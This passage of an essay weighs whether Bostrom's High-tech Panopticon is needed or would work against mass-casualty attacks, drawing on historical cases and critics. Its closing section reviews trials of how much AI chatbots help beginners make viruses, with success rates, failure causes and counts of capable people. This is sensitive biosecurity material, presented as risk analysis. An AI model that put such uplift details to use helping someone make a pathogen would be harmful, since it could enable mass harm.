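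Tabarrok also suggests making buildings from advanced materials that resist explosions, and using the cheap nuclear energy to power vehicles so that people could live far apart. No known material would protect a building close to a nuclear explosion. Cheap transport would make it easier for people to spread out, but four billion city dwellers would still need an enormous amount of land.

Shortening the assembly time to two minutes has the opposite effect, because it removes the society's last defense without adding a new one.

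### Whether a High-tech Panopticon would stop enough attacks

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with an imagined system called the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby.

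Anything suspicious goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymized clip, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it needs investigating.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thinks the system might save money by preventing ordinary crime. For round-the-clock monitoring, $140 a year is 1.6 cents an hour, which would have to cover the wearable tag, network, storage and analysis. Costs are falling, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes AI as bringing a "dramatic reduction" in the cost and labor of surveillance at scale.

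Officers would be a small part of the cost. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand every day and an officer spent ten minutes on each, the world would need about 170,000 officers on duty each day, or roughly 280,000 on the payroll.

A government could therefore probably afford the system, but Bostrom does not estimate what share of attacks it would stop. To stop an attack, the tag has to be recording, the software has to detect the preparations, the officer has to take them seriously, and a patrol has to arrive in time and overpower the attacker. In the example with 1,000 attempts a year, half of which would work, police must intercept more than 99.8 per cent to keep successes below one a year. If each of the five steps independently succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the system would intercept only 95 per cent, and about 25 attacks a year would succeed. Reaching 99.8 per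 cent would require each step to fail no more than once in 2,500 attempts, and keeping the yearly risk of any success below 1 per cent would require each to fail less than once in 250,000.

Long preparation gives the police many chances to catch a plotter. Even if the system had only a 50 per cent chance of catching a plotter on any one day, somebody who needed 20 days would escape about once in a million times. But this assumes that the chance of being caught each day is independent of the days before. An attacker who has found a cellar where the software notices nothing wrong will be just as safe there tomorrow. If more than two plotters in every 1,000 found a permanent blind spot, the system would miss the 99.8 per cent target even if it caught everybody else.

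On these figures, the Panopticon looks much more promising against a weapon that takes months to build and that few people attempt than against one that takes an afternoon and that hundreds attempt. Other defenses are hardest to find against the second kind. Knowing about the tags might also discourage some attackers who care about succeeding, but nobody can say how many.

### The states that refuse

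If a weapon could start a pandemic, every state would have to take part in preventive policing. Bostrom compares a state that refused on grounds of personal freedom to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that the danger to everyone else would be far greater.

A high interception rate would be possible only if very few people lived in states that refused to take part. Suppose plotters are spread evenly across the world's population, and police in the participating states catch every plotter there. If 99.8 per cent of all plotters must be intercepted, the states that refuse can together hold no more than 0.2 per cent of the world's population, or about 16 million people, which is fewer than live in the Netherlands. For 99.998 per cent, the limit is about 160,000 people, fewer than live in Samoa. Both limits would be lower if plotters moved to unpoliced countries.

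The need for every state to join is strongest for contagious weapons, because a virus can cross a border in a passenger's lungs. A bomb-maker in a country without surveillance still has to bring the bomb across a border or into a port, where somebody may find it.

Bostrom thinks an effective global institution could compel reluctant states. He adds that, for the vulnerable world hypothesis, one dominant superpower that could impose a scheme on everybody else in an emergency would be enough. But he notes that holdouts and domestic opposition can delay international agreements for decades. A surveillance system might therefore work perfectly in every country that adopts it and still fail to stop a pandemic because the last few governments had not signed.

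### Combining defenses that each work partly

Each of the six premises is either true or false, but most defenses work to some degree. Suppose 100 people a year try to use a weapon that kills 10,000 at a time, and half of the attempts would work, so that 500,000 people would die each year without any defense. Licensing the ingredients stops 60 per cent of the attempts, tips help detectives stop half of the remaining plotters, and shelters and medical treatment save 70 per cent of the victims. That leaves 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, of the original deaths, which is 30,000 a year. This is still a grave problem, but it is less than a tenth of the current number of murders worldwide.

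None of these defenses would be enough alone, so someone who tested them one at a time might conclude that only policing was left. But the multiplication assumes that the defenses fail independently, and people who get past the licensing rules are probably more careful than average. If detectives caught only a fifth of them, 48,000 people would die.

Combined defenses do much less against the most destructive weapons. In this example, licensing and detectives would still let through ten attacks a year, which no society could survive if each attack killed a billion people. But they would make the surveillance system's task easier. If other measures stopped 80 per cent of the 1,000 attempts in the larger example, the system would have to intercept 99 per cent of the rest, instead of 99.8 per cent of all 1,000.

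Bostrom suggests starting with partial solutions, such as better tracking of biological materials and support for whistleblowers, though he cautions that the protection may be partial and temporary.

### Properties that change over time

A weapon can satisfy all six premises and later stop doing so, because people may develop protection against it or, as Bostrom notes, lose the ability to make it. In a February 2026 interview with Gulan Media, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, he said that AI and biotechnology were "at least a little bit off" from a possible stage at which civilization would be vulnerable to destruction.

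In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous at all. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking. He quotes a 2018 comment by Anders Sandberg, co-author of the risk-chain model, who had looked at a historical index of how lethal weapons are. Sandberg found that lethality rose ever more steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

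This is a reason to doubt that a weapon like easy nukes is close, at least as things stood in 2018. It is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, since nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from the history of artillery. A reader of Hanson's post also pointed out that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build.

Tabarrok thinks faster progress would shorten the dangerous periods or prevent them. In his version of Bostrom's urn, every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn. If people draw many balls at once, they are more likely to draw the antidote before the weapon or together with it. If an antidote would come ten years after a weapon, doubling the pace of invention cuts the wait to five years.

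A shorter wait for protection helps most when few people can attack. If a billion people could destroy a city, even five years without protection would be enough to devastate civilization at the rates given earlier.

Another commenter on Tabarrok's essay objected that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, while people may need protection everywhere and all the time. Tabarrok answered that relative cost matters, so the antidote to a virus that costs $5 per infection might have to be a vaccine at $1 a dose. That is a reasonable definition, but it makes it much harder to believe that every weapon has an antidote. Building factories and vaccinating people also takes time, and faster research does not shorten that time proportionally.

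The same commenter suggested that if the need for policing is temporary, the surveillance could in principle be temporary too. But Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that a surveillance architecture "would be difficult to dismantle" once established.

### Attackers the system would create

Some of the people who run a surveillance system might misuse the power it gives them. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there is about a one-in-four chance that a force of 280,000 officers includes at least one. That probably understates the danger, because people who wanted to do harm would have a reason to apply. An officer could ignore a friend's preparations or sell information about blind spots. In Bostrom's design, software and other people monitor the officers, which would help against individuals but less against those at the top. Bostrom notes that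 the leaders of the attempted Soviet coup in August 1991 held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases during the attempt.

Tabarrok goes further and treats the global surveillance state as a catastrophic risk in itself. He expects at least 15 per cent of the population to resist it, so a state that executed its opponents could reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Both the 15 per cent figure and the executions are guesses. His claim that many of the deadliest events in history were states killing or starving their own people is better supported.

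The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could also enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He fears that stricter policing would radicalize more people, whose threats would then justify still stricter policing. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites aliens to invade Earth after her father is beaten to death during the Cultural Revolution. If surveillance doubled the number of willing attackers in the billion-person example, police would have to intercept 99.9 per cent of attempts instead of 99.8 per cent.

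A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Ćirković does not estimate the size of the effect. His argument is also about whether policing would work, not whether it is needed, and he accepts that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon could be necessary.

### Whether the discovery has to happen

All six premises assume that the weapon exists and that people know how to make it. Bostrom's hypothesis is likewise conditional on continued technological development. Ćirković finds that condition ambiguous and thinks it comes close to begging the question. He asks why, if the danger comes from uncontrolled invention, a society should wait for dangerous technologies to appear before turning to surveillance.

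He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, like the trees in strategy games that show what each invention leads to. Researchers could then see which branches were dangerous and avoid them. He says a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every detail of its thousands of parts, because the mechanic knows what each group of parts does. Bostrom's opposition to research on laser separation of uranium is a limited version of the same idea.

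Someone has to understand a danger well enough to identify it, and they may then also know how to cause it. The magnesium planet is the clearest case, because once its chemists knew why fire was dangerous, they would also know how to start a fire. Bostrom similarly warns that risk assessment can itself spread hazardous information.

Mapping works better when it takes long, difficult work to get from recognizing a danger to being able to cause it. With mirror bacteria, for example, biologists could describe the threat years before anyone could build the organism, and many of them stopped working toward it. For weapons of that kind, the six premises may never apply.

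### Seeming unavoidable after a shock

Bostrom expects that after the ruin of a few great cities, most people would see the High-tech Panopticon as an urgent priority. He may well be right about public opinion, but a disaster is poor evidence for most of the premises. It shows how much harm one attack can do, but not whether thousands of others could repeat it, whether a filter or restricted access to a material would have stopped it, or whether officers watching the attacker would have arrived in time.

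Suppose a nuclear explosion destroys a port. If the bomb was a warhead stolen from an army depot, governments should guard their depots better, and making everyone wear a camera would add very little. If somebody built the bomb from glass and a battery, guarding depots better would not help. The television pictures on the first evening would look the same in both cases, and the demands for surveillance might be the same too. Investigators would need to find out what the bomb was made of and how long it took to build, and parliament might vote on surveillance before they did.

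Hanson applies the legal saying "bad cases make bad law" to this kind of reasoning. He worries that very unlikely but extreme scenarios are a poor guide to policy, partly because equally extreme scenarios may be reasons to oppose stronger government, and people find it hard to compare the two.

Societies could also adopt surveillance without a shock or a need for it. Bostrom thinks they may drift towards it through advertising, consumer applications and the prevention of small-scale crime, because each step is convenient, until one more step would complete the Panopticon.

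People may not recognize a real need for preventive policing if nobody has yet used the weapon and officials cannot explain the danger without teaching the method.

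## Destructive means that societies tolerated without mass surveillance

Petrol, lorries, guns and fertilizer are cheap, and attackers have used each to kill dozens of people or more at a time. Governments usually responded by changing trains, buildings or the rules for shops, and rarely by watching everybody. The table lists one attack for each of seven means.

| Means | Attack | Deaths | What the authorities did |
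|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | Port Arthur, Australia, 1996 | 35 | Banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, bought back about 650,000 guns |
| Vehicle | Nice, 2016 | 86 | Put up bollards, sent armed patrols, added cameras |
| Petrol | Daegu underground, South Korea, 2003 | 192 | Replaced flammable trains |
| Fertilizer bomb | Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 | Set security standards for federal buildings |
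| Poison | Cyanide in painkillers, Chicago, 1982 | 7 | Required tamper-resistant packaging |
| Airliner flown by its own pilot | Germanwings, French Alps, 2015 | 150, including the co-pilot | Required psychological assessment of pilots |
| Drone | US base in Jordan, 2024 | 3 | Bombed militia sites in Iraq and Syria |

### Changing the target

Two men attacked South Korean underground trains with petrol 22 years apart, so we can compare the target before and after the authorities improved it. In Daegu, a 56-year-old man lit two litres of petrol he had carried aboard in a shampoo bottle. According to the Korea Herald's *In 2003's Daegu, disaster plays out underground* (2023), a second train pulled in beside the first three minutes later, and over 100 people died on it because its driver locked the doors by taking the master key when he left. Roh, Hur and colleagues (2004), in *Early Response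 System And Improvement Of Fire Safety Performance*, blame poor communication between drivers and controllers, and carriage interiors that burned easily and gave off toxic smoke.

By 2009 South Korea had retired every carriage with flammable materials. On 31 May 2025 a 67-year-old man poured petrol along the floor of a Seoul train carrying 481 people through a tunnel under the Han River. Flames filled the carriage within 20 seconds, but they burned mostly rubbish and belongings, and passengers and staff put them out before firefighters arrived. Nobody died. Moon (2025), in *Video shows Seoul subway arson had all the makings of catastrophe*, credits preparation rather than luck. But prosecutors said a delay of even a few seconds would probably have led to deaths, so luck helped too. Live monitoring did not help, because the control centre could not see the train's camera feeds. The improvements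 since the Daegu disaster cost more than 340 billion won, or about $250 million, according to *‘Near repeat’ of Daegu disaster averted in Seoul subway fire*. That is about $5 for each South Korean.

Nobody has found an equally good remedy for lorry attacks. Nice was already the most heavily surveilled city in France when a man drove a lorry through crowds on its promenade in 2016 (New Statesman, 2017). The country was also under a state of emergency, which the government had declared after gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in Paris the previous November. Police could search homes and confine suspects to their homes without first asking a judge. New bollards prevent a repeat of the attack on the promenade, but a driver can choose another street.

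In 1995, Timothy McVeigh destroyed a third of a federal office building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made from fertilizer and fuel. Before that year, the United States had no minimum security standards for its civilian federal buildings, according to FEMA's *Interagency Security Committee (ISC)*. According to the National Academies, Congress ordered a study of marking explosives, making their ingredients inert and licensing buyers. In 2007 it passed a law to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer McVeigh used. The Department of Homeland Security published draft rules in 2011 but had brought none into force a decade later, although the European Union was by then restricting the same chemical. The police caught McVeigh without surveillance. An officer stopped him 90 minutes after the explosion because his car had no licence plate, according to the Center for Homeland Defense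 and Security's *Oklahoma City Bombing*.

No court has convicted anyone of the Chicago poisonings, but new packaging made the method harder for everyone. It protects people from poison added in shops, but not from someone who poisons a family meal.

The Germanwings crash showed that a defense against one attacker can help another. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, used the door to keep out his captain. French investigators recommended no change to the doors because they considered attackers in the cabin a greater risk than suicidal pilots. According to Fortune (2016), they also declined to endorse a rule that two people must always be in the cockpit. AVweb's *EASA Expands Mental-Health Rules For Pilots* reports that European regulators later required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they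 start work and to test crews for alcohol. These checks are a form of preventive policing, but they cover one profession whose members all have known employers.

Policy on small drones is the least settled. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a Lowy Institute report, finds that violent plots using drones have increased sharply over five years and that domestic defenses do not match the threat. Armies and militias have caused most of the deaths so far. The drone in Jordan belonged to an Iraqi militia, according to Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots*, and in February 2026 a Sudanese paramilitary group killed at least 24 people in a vehicle carrying displaced families, according to an Associated Press report in NDTV's *Drone Attacks*. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* recommends jamming, physical barriers and interception. The United States requires most drones to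 broadcast their identity and position, which lets police track a drone without following its owner. An attacker can still build one that does not broadcast.

### Dynamite and the anarchists

Dynamite is the closest historical parallel to a discovery that suddenly gives private individuals new destructive power. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 for mining and construction. It was cheap and easy to carry, and industry depended on it. *The First Global Terrorists Were Anarchists in the 1890s* calls it "the first widely available weapon of mass destruction". Irish nationalists known as Fenians bombed British targets with it from 1881 to 1885. Anarchists in Europe and the Americas adopted "propaganda by the deed", the idea that a spectacular attack would win more support than pamphlets.

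*The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009) counts at least 160 people killed and about 500 injured by anarchists' bombs, guns and daggers between 1880 and 1914, excluding the Russian Empire. That is fewer than five deaths a year across sixteen countries. Public fear was out of proportion to this toll, partly because the victims included presidents and monarchs and partly because newspapers presented unrelated attacks as one worldwide conspiracy.

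Russia had a far higher toll. After the revolution of 1905, when the state had temporarily lost control, political killers murdered about 4,000 people in two years. One historian estimates that anarchists committed at least half of those murders. That is roughly 200 times the yearly rate in all the other countries together. Russians had no better weapons than other Europeans, so the difference must have come from how many people were willing to kill and how well the police could function.

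Governments first regulated the explosives themselves, and in some places controls on buyers came much later. Britain controlled the making and sale of gunpowder and dynamite from 1875, according to The Conversation's *The first bomb disposal expert*, and from 1883 it and several other European states passed laws against the criminal use of explosives. American federal law did not require everyone who bought explosives in peacetime to hold a licence or permit until 2002.

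Governments then turned to the anarchists themselves, and at least thirteen countries passed laws specifically against propaganda by the deed. Some of these laws made it a crime to belong to an anarchist association. In 1898, after an Italian anarchist killed the Empress of Austria in Switzerland, European governments met secretly in Rome for the first international conference on terrorism. Their police chiefs agreed off the record to exchange more information. The conference also promoted a French method of describing the fixed features of a face, such as the shape of the ear. Its advocate said it would work "like a universal eye" once an officer had taken 30 two-hour lessons. In 1904 ten states signed a secret protocol in St Petersburg on expelling anarchists and sharing information about them. Britain, France, Italy and the United States did not sign, but Italy built its own network of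 police and informers from Buenos Aires to Constantinople.

The informers sometimes prevented attacks. In 1906 Italian police found three bombs near a railway line on which the king was about to travel. But some informers also caused violence. In 1902 an informer whom the Italian police in London had dismissed fired three shots at the King of the Belgians, using a revolver he had bought with their money. In Barcelona, Joan Rull planted bombs that the authorities were paying him to help find.

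Jensen concludes that good intelligence helped, but that police measures were not the main reason anarchist attacks declined in most of Europe after 1900. Trade unions and socialist parties gave discontented workers another outlet. Giovanni Giolitti, Italy's dominant politician, refused to pass special laws against anarchists and treated their attacks as the acts of delinquents and the mentally ill. Spain did pass special laws and set up special squads, whose cruelty provoked revenge, and the attacks continued. This contrast is better evidence than a novel for Ćirković's fear that harsh policing can create attackers, but it is based on a few countries that differed in many other ways.

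The governments of the 1890s could not have watched everybody. Most countries did not require passports, and police had no reliable way to identify a stranger. After an Italian immigrant from Paterson, New Jersey, killed the King of Italy in 1900, the town's police chief told journalists that Paterson had no anarchists. The town was one of the largest anarchist centres in the United States, but the chief spoke no Italian. Societies got through the period without mass surveillance, which is evidence that they didn't need it, but its absence doesn't show that anyone judged it unnecessary.

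### Why the harm stayed within bounds

The most important reason is that each attack did limited harm. Even the deadliest attacks in the table by one or two people killed fewer than 200 each. The nineteen hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed 2,977 people, or about 157 per hijacker, which is close to the toll of the Germanwings crash.

The second reason is that very few people want to carry out such attacks. Over a billion people can drive. If each year one in a million of them did what the driver in Nice did, they would kill more than 86,000 people. Attacks that deadly are so rare that the yearly share of drivers who commit them must be below one in a hundred million.

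Protecting targets and spotting signs of preparation explain less of why societies tolerated these means, and how much they explain varies by weapon. Fire-resistant trains help against petrol, but a city cannot put bollards along every pavement to stop lorries. A large purchase of fertilizer may look odd to a supplier, whereas filling a can with petrol or renting a lorry looks ordinary. Societies therefore tolerate petrol and lorries almost entirely because the harm is limited and attackers are few.

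Two other explanations are that societies were lucky and that the attackers were incompetent. Luck affects single cases, as in Seoul. But hundreds of millions of people have had petrol, guns and vehicles for decades, and luck tends to even out over so many opportunities. Luck better explains the absence of nuclear terrorism, because there have been few serious attempts.

Incompetence explains more of the low toll from bombs. In 2010 Faisal Shahzad left a car bomb in Times Square that contained a kind of fertilizer that could not explode, and a street vendor noticed the smoke. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed for similar reasons. But the man in Daegu needed only a bottle and a lighter. Where an attack takes no skill, the toll must be low because few people are willing to carry one out. If a weapon became easier to use, people would lose whatever protection its users' incompetence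 had provided.

### When fear did bring broad monitoring

Within ten weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress made the federal government responsible for screening all airline passengers. Officials now also compare every passenger's name with watch lists. But this monitoring takes place at an airport, which a hijacker has to pass through, and it ends with the journey. It is hard to say how many attacks the monitoring has prevented, because hijackings were already rare in the United States and stronger cockpit doors were introduced at about the same time.

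The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, also began collecting telephone records in bulk after the attacks. The records included the numbers, date, time and length of nearly every call that certain telephone companies handled, but not what anybody said. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then investigated it with access to classified material.

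An analyst started from a "seed", a phone number that one of 22 officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and so on for three "hops". If each number had contact with 100 others and none overlapped, one seed would lead to 100 numbers at the first hop, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third. The Board recommended an immediate reduction from three hops to two while the programme lasted.

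*Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), the chairman's testimony to Congress, reports that the Board identified no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation. The Board knew of no instance in which the records had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Mostly the records gave further leads on people investigators already knew, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. The Board found no deliberate abuse, but it recommended ending the programme.

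Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed that recommendation. Brand argued in a separate statement in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) that the records might prove useful only during another large plot, when analysts had to trace connections quickly. Bostrom makes a similar case for keeping a surveillance system on standby. In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower system that left the records with the telephone companies. According to Setzer's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (2020), that system had produced one significant investigation by the time the NSA suspended it in 2019.

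The results are only weak evidence about cameras in every home. A plotter's call records look much like anyone else's, and someone planning alone may call nobody, but a camera might see the bomb. Also, if there were few unknown plots, even an excellent system could not have found many. But if plots are that rare, there is reason to doubt that monitoring everyone is worthwhile against weapons that do limited harm.

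China went much further in its western region of Xinjiang after attackers killed dozens of people with knives, vehicles and explosives in 2013 and 2014. The authorities installed dense networks of cameras and checkpoints, collected residents' biometric data, and in some places made shops engrave the buyer's identity code on kitchen knives. They treated a largely Muslim population as suspects because of weapons that nearly every other country tolerates without mass surveillance. A government's use of such surveillance is therefore not evidence that it was unavoidable.

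### Whether the balance between attack and defense ever changes

Some critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis argue that new technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defense for long. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen to about a millionth of what it was, yet biological attacks have not become noticeably more common. The rate of death in war shows almost no trend between 1400 and 2013, although weapons advanced from swords to aircraft. One explanation is that every attacker must also defend. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that favours attack also makes its users easier to attack.

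This evidence is weaker than it looks. Machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders until tanks arrived. Deaths in war could stay level through such changes because governments that can easily attack their neighbours are also in danger from them, and they arm or negotiate accordingly. Cheap sequencing makes it easier to read DNA, but an attacker's main difficulties are building and handling a virus. The record on computers mostly predates AI systems that can carry out attacks themselves.

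The explanation also does not work for people who do not expect to survive, such as somebody who drives a lorry into a crowd, because they will have no territory to hold afterwards. It may be right about rival states and still give little reassurance about the apocalyptic residual.

Robin Hanson's doubt that small groups are becoming more dangerous does apply to such attackers. His post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier.

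Kelly's claim is hard to believe for guns. In Las Vegas in 2017, one man fired more than 1,000 rounds in about ten minutes and killed 60 people, while a man with a musket could have fired perhaps 30 rounds in that time. The claim is more plausible for all destructive means taken together. People could start fires in crowded buildings 2,000 years ago, and the deadliest attack in the table used fire. In that attack, modern technology contributed the crowded train in a tunnel as much as the petrol.

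The lack of a rising trend in deaths is evidence against the claim that the danger has already been growing steadily. But it would not settle how much harm a lone attacker could do, since deaths also depend on how many people want to kill.

### How far the record applies to unbounded weapons

All the weapons in this record do limited harm. Suppose attackers worldwide carry out 20 massacres a year with such weapons and kill 150 people each time. That is 3,000 deaths, a small fraction of all murders. If each of the 20 attackers instead used a weapon that killed a million people, 20 million would die. The record gives some idea of how often people attack, though fewer might be willing to kill a million. It gives no reason to think a society could tolerate deaths on that scale.

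The sample is also biased toward destructive means that turned out to be tolerable, because it includes only what ordinary people may own. Societies tolerated private ownership of petrol and dynamite partly because they could absorb the worst that one person could do with them, whereas governments keep plutonium and smallpox under guard and out of private hands.

Even an unbiased record would be short. If ordinary people had gained access to ten serious weapons, none of them unbounded, the chance that the next one would be unbounded would be 1 in 12 under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened. After a hundred such weapons, it would be 1 in 102. The rule assumes that the next weapon resembles the earlier ones, and someone who thinks that biology or AI differs from petrol in this respect will reject that assumption.

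The critics can answer that people also thought dynamite was different. Newspapers and ministers of the 1890s feared the collapse of civilization, but outside Russia the attacks killed fewer than five people a year. That is a good reason to distrust alarm about a new weapon until somebody has worked out how much harm one use can do. A dynamite explosion could harm only the people near it, but a contagious virus has no such limit.

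## Where AI-assisted biology falls

Trained biologists can already make some viruses from their genetic sequences. Whether AI-assisted biology makes preventive policing seem unavoidable depends on how many other people AI will enable to do this, how much harm the viruses could cause, and how well suppliers, AI companies and doctors can protect people without watching everyone.

AI could help an attacker in two main ways. A chatbot can explain a procedure and suggest why it failed, as an experienced colleague would, which mainly affects how many people could make a known virus. A biological design tool, a model trained on genetic or protein data, can propose sequences that do not occur in nature, which could lead to viruses that no immune system has encountered.

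Righetti's estimates cover only "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Weapons that do not spread, such as anthrax, and state programmes need separate analysis.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the improvement that AI gives a person compared with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Each worked alone for eight weeks, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known sequence. Half had only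 the internet, and the other half also had the leading chatbots of the time, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group techniques or told them which materials to choose.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplying it by 2.6. A trial would need about 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling, from 6 to 12 per cent.

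Hong and colleagues also tracked partial progress, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided to pool the tasks after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the main result.

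During the trial, participants who had AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

AI makes a much larger difference when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without it across eight sets of biology tasks. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But they did worse than the AI systems alone, so even on computer tasks they didn't make full use of the chatbots.

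### Clumsy hands or bad advice

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts doubt on one way to reconcile the two trials, which is that chatbots supply knowledge but cannot supply the skill that laboratory work depends on. The paper is a later reanalysis of the Active Site trial for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, based on participants' notebooks and chat transcripts.

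They looked closely at a task that began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a catalogue, which takes no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as choosing correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so inexperience at the bench seemed to be the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, and the notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Of the 60, 27 used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method, often after bad advice from a chatbot. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41 per cent) did.

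If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The true figure is probably lower, because people who noticed the chatbot's mistakes may also have been more careful at the bench. But the reanalysis fits another result from the trial, where the last step of this task was the only one of 22 steps in which the AI group was behind.

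Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but only another laboratory trial can confirm it.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), a second group at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. By their account, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one. Learning to follow a whole procedure and spot common failures takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills, which hundreds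 of thousands of people already have.

The Active Site trial offers some evidence for both sides. Only nine of the 153 participants finished, although they had all the materials on site and up to 156 hours in the laboratory, about a month of full-time work. But that is about 6 per cent, well above the 1 per cent of science graduates who Righetti thinks could make a known virus. The comparison is rough, because the trial was far easier than an attack. The organisers supplied the laboratory and chose a harmless virus, and nobody had to work in secret.

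Olvera's interviewees and Jia's group mainly disagree about whether an attacker would run into problems that no manual covers. If an attacker would, years of experience matter, and a chatbot that could diagnose those problems would also matter a great deal.

### Newer models, trained biologists and robots

Chatbots have improved most at laboratory troubleshooting, where the 2025 models failed. The strongest now outperform experts in evaluations of this skill, according to Scharfman and Strahle (2026) in *Biosecurity Strategy*, who cite SecureBio's pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models scored 44 per cent on a different troubleshooting test, compared with 54 per cent for experts. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in making drugs. Axios' *A roadmap for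 safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not make this kind of research ability generally available in its most capable model.

These results come from evaluations and design work, so they don't show how many beginners would now finish the Active Site tasks. Much of the earlier failure came from wrong advice, so 5.2 per cent is probably too low an estimate for current models.

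The larger gap in the evidence concerns trained biologists. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of how much AI helps people who already have experience, only written tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report from April 2026, found that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on plans for a catastrophic scenario when they had AI, compared with 0.37 with the internet alone, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. In a 2024 test by OpenAI, GPT-4 improved experts' accuracy more than students', but neither gain was statistically significant. The earlier calculation about near-experts showed that someone who lacks one or two steps becomes dangerous before a beginner does, so a trial of beginners could show little change for some time after AI had made a real difference to people with training.

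Automated laboratories such as AutoDNA, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, could make manual skill less important. Robots would weaken the tacit knowledge barrier whichever side is right about it today. They might also add a checkpoint, because a company that runs experiments remotely can vet customers and refuse suspicious jobs, as DNA suppliers can. People who own their own robots would not face this check.

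### What more attackers would mean

By a rough estimate from Righetti's figures, about 330,000 people could make a known virus if nobody interfered. If AI made everybody without a biology doctorate 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the number would rise to about 460,000. At 2.62 times, the top of the trial's range, it would be about 820,000.

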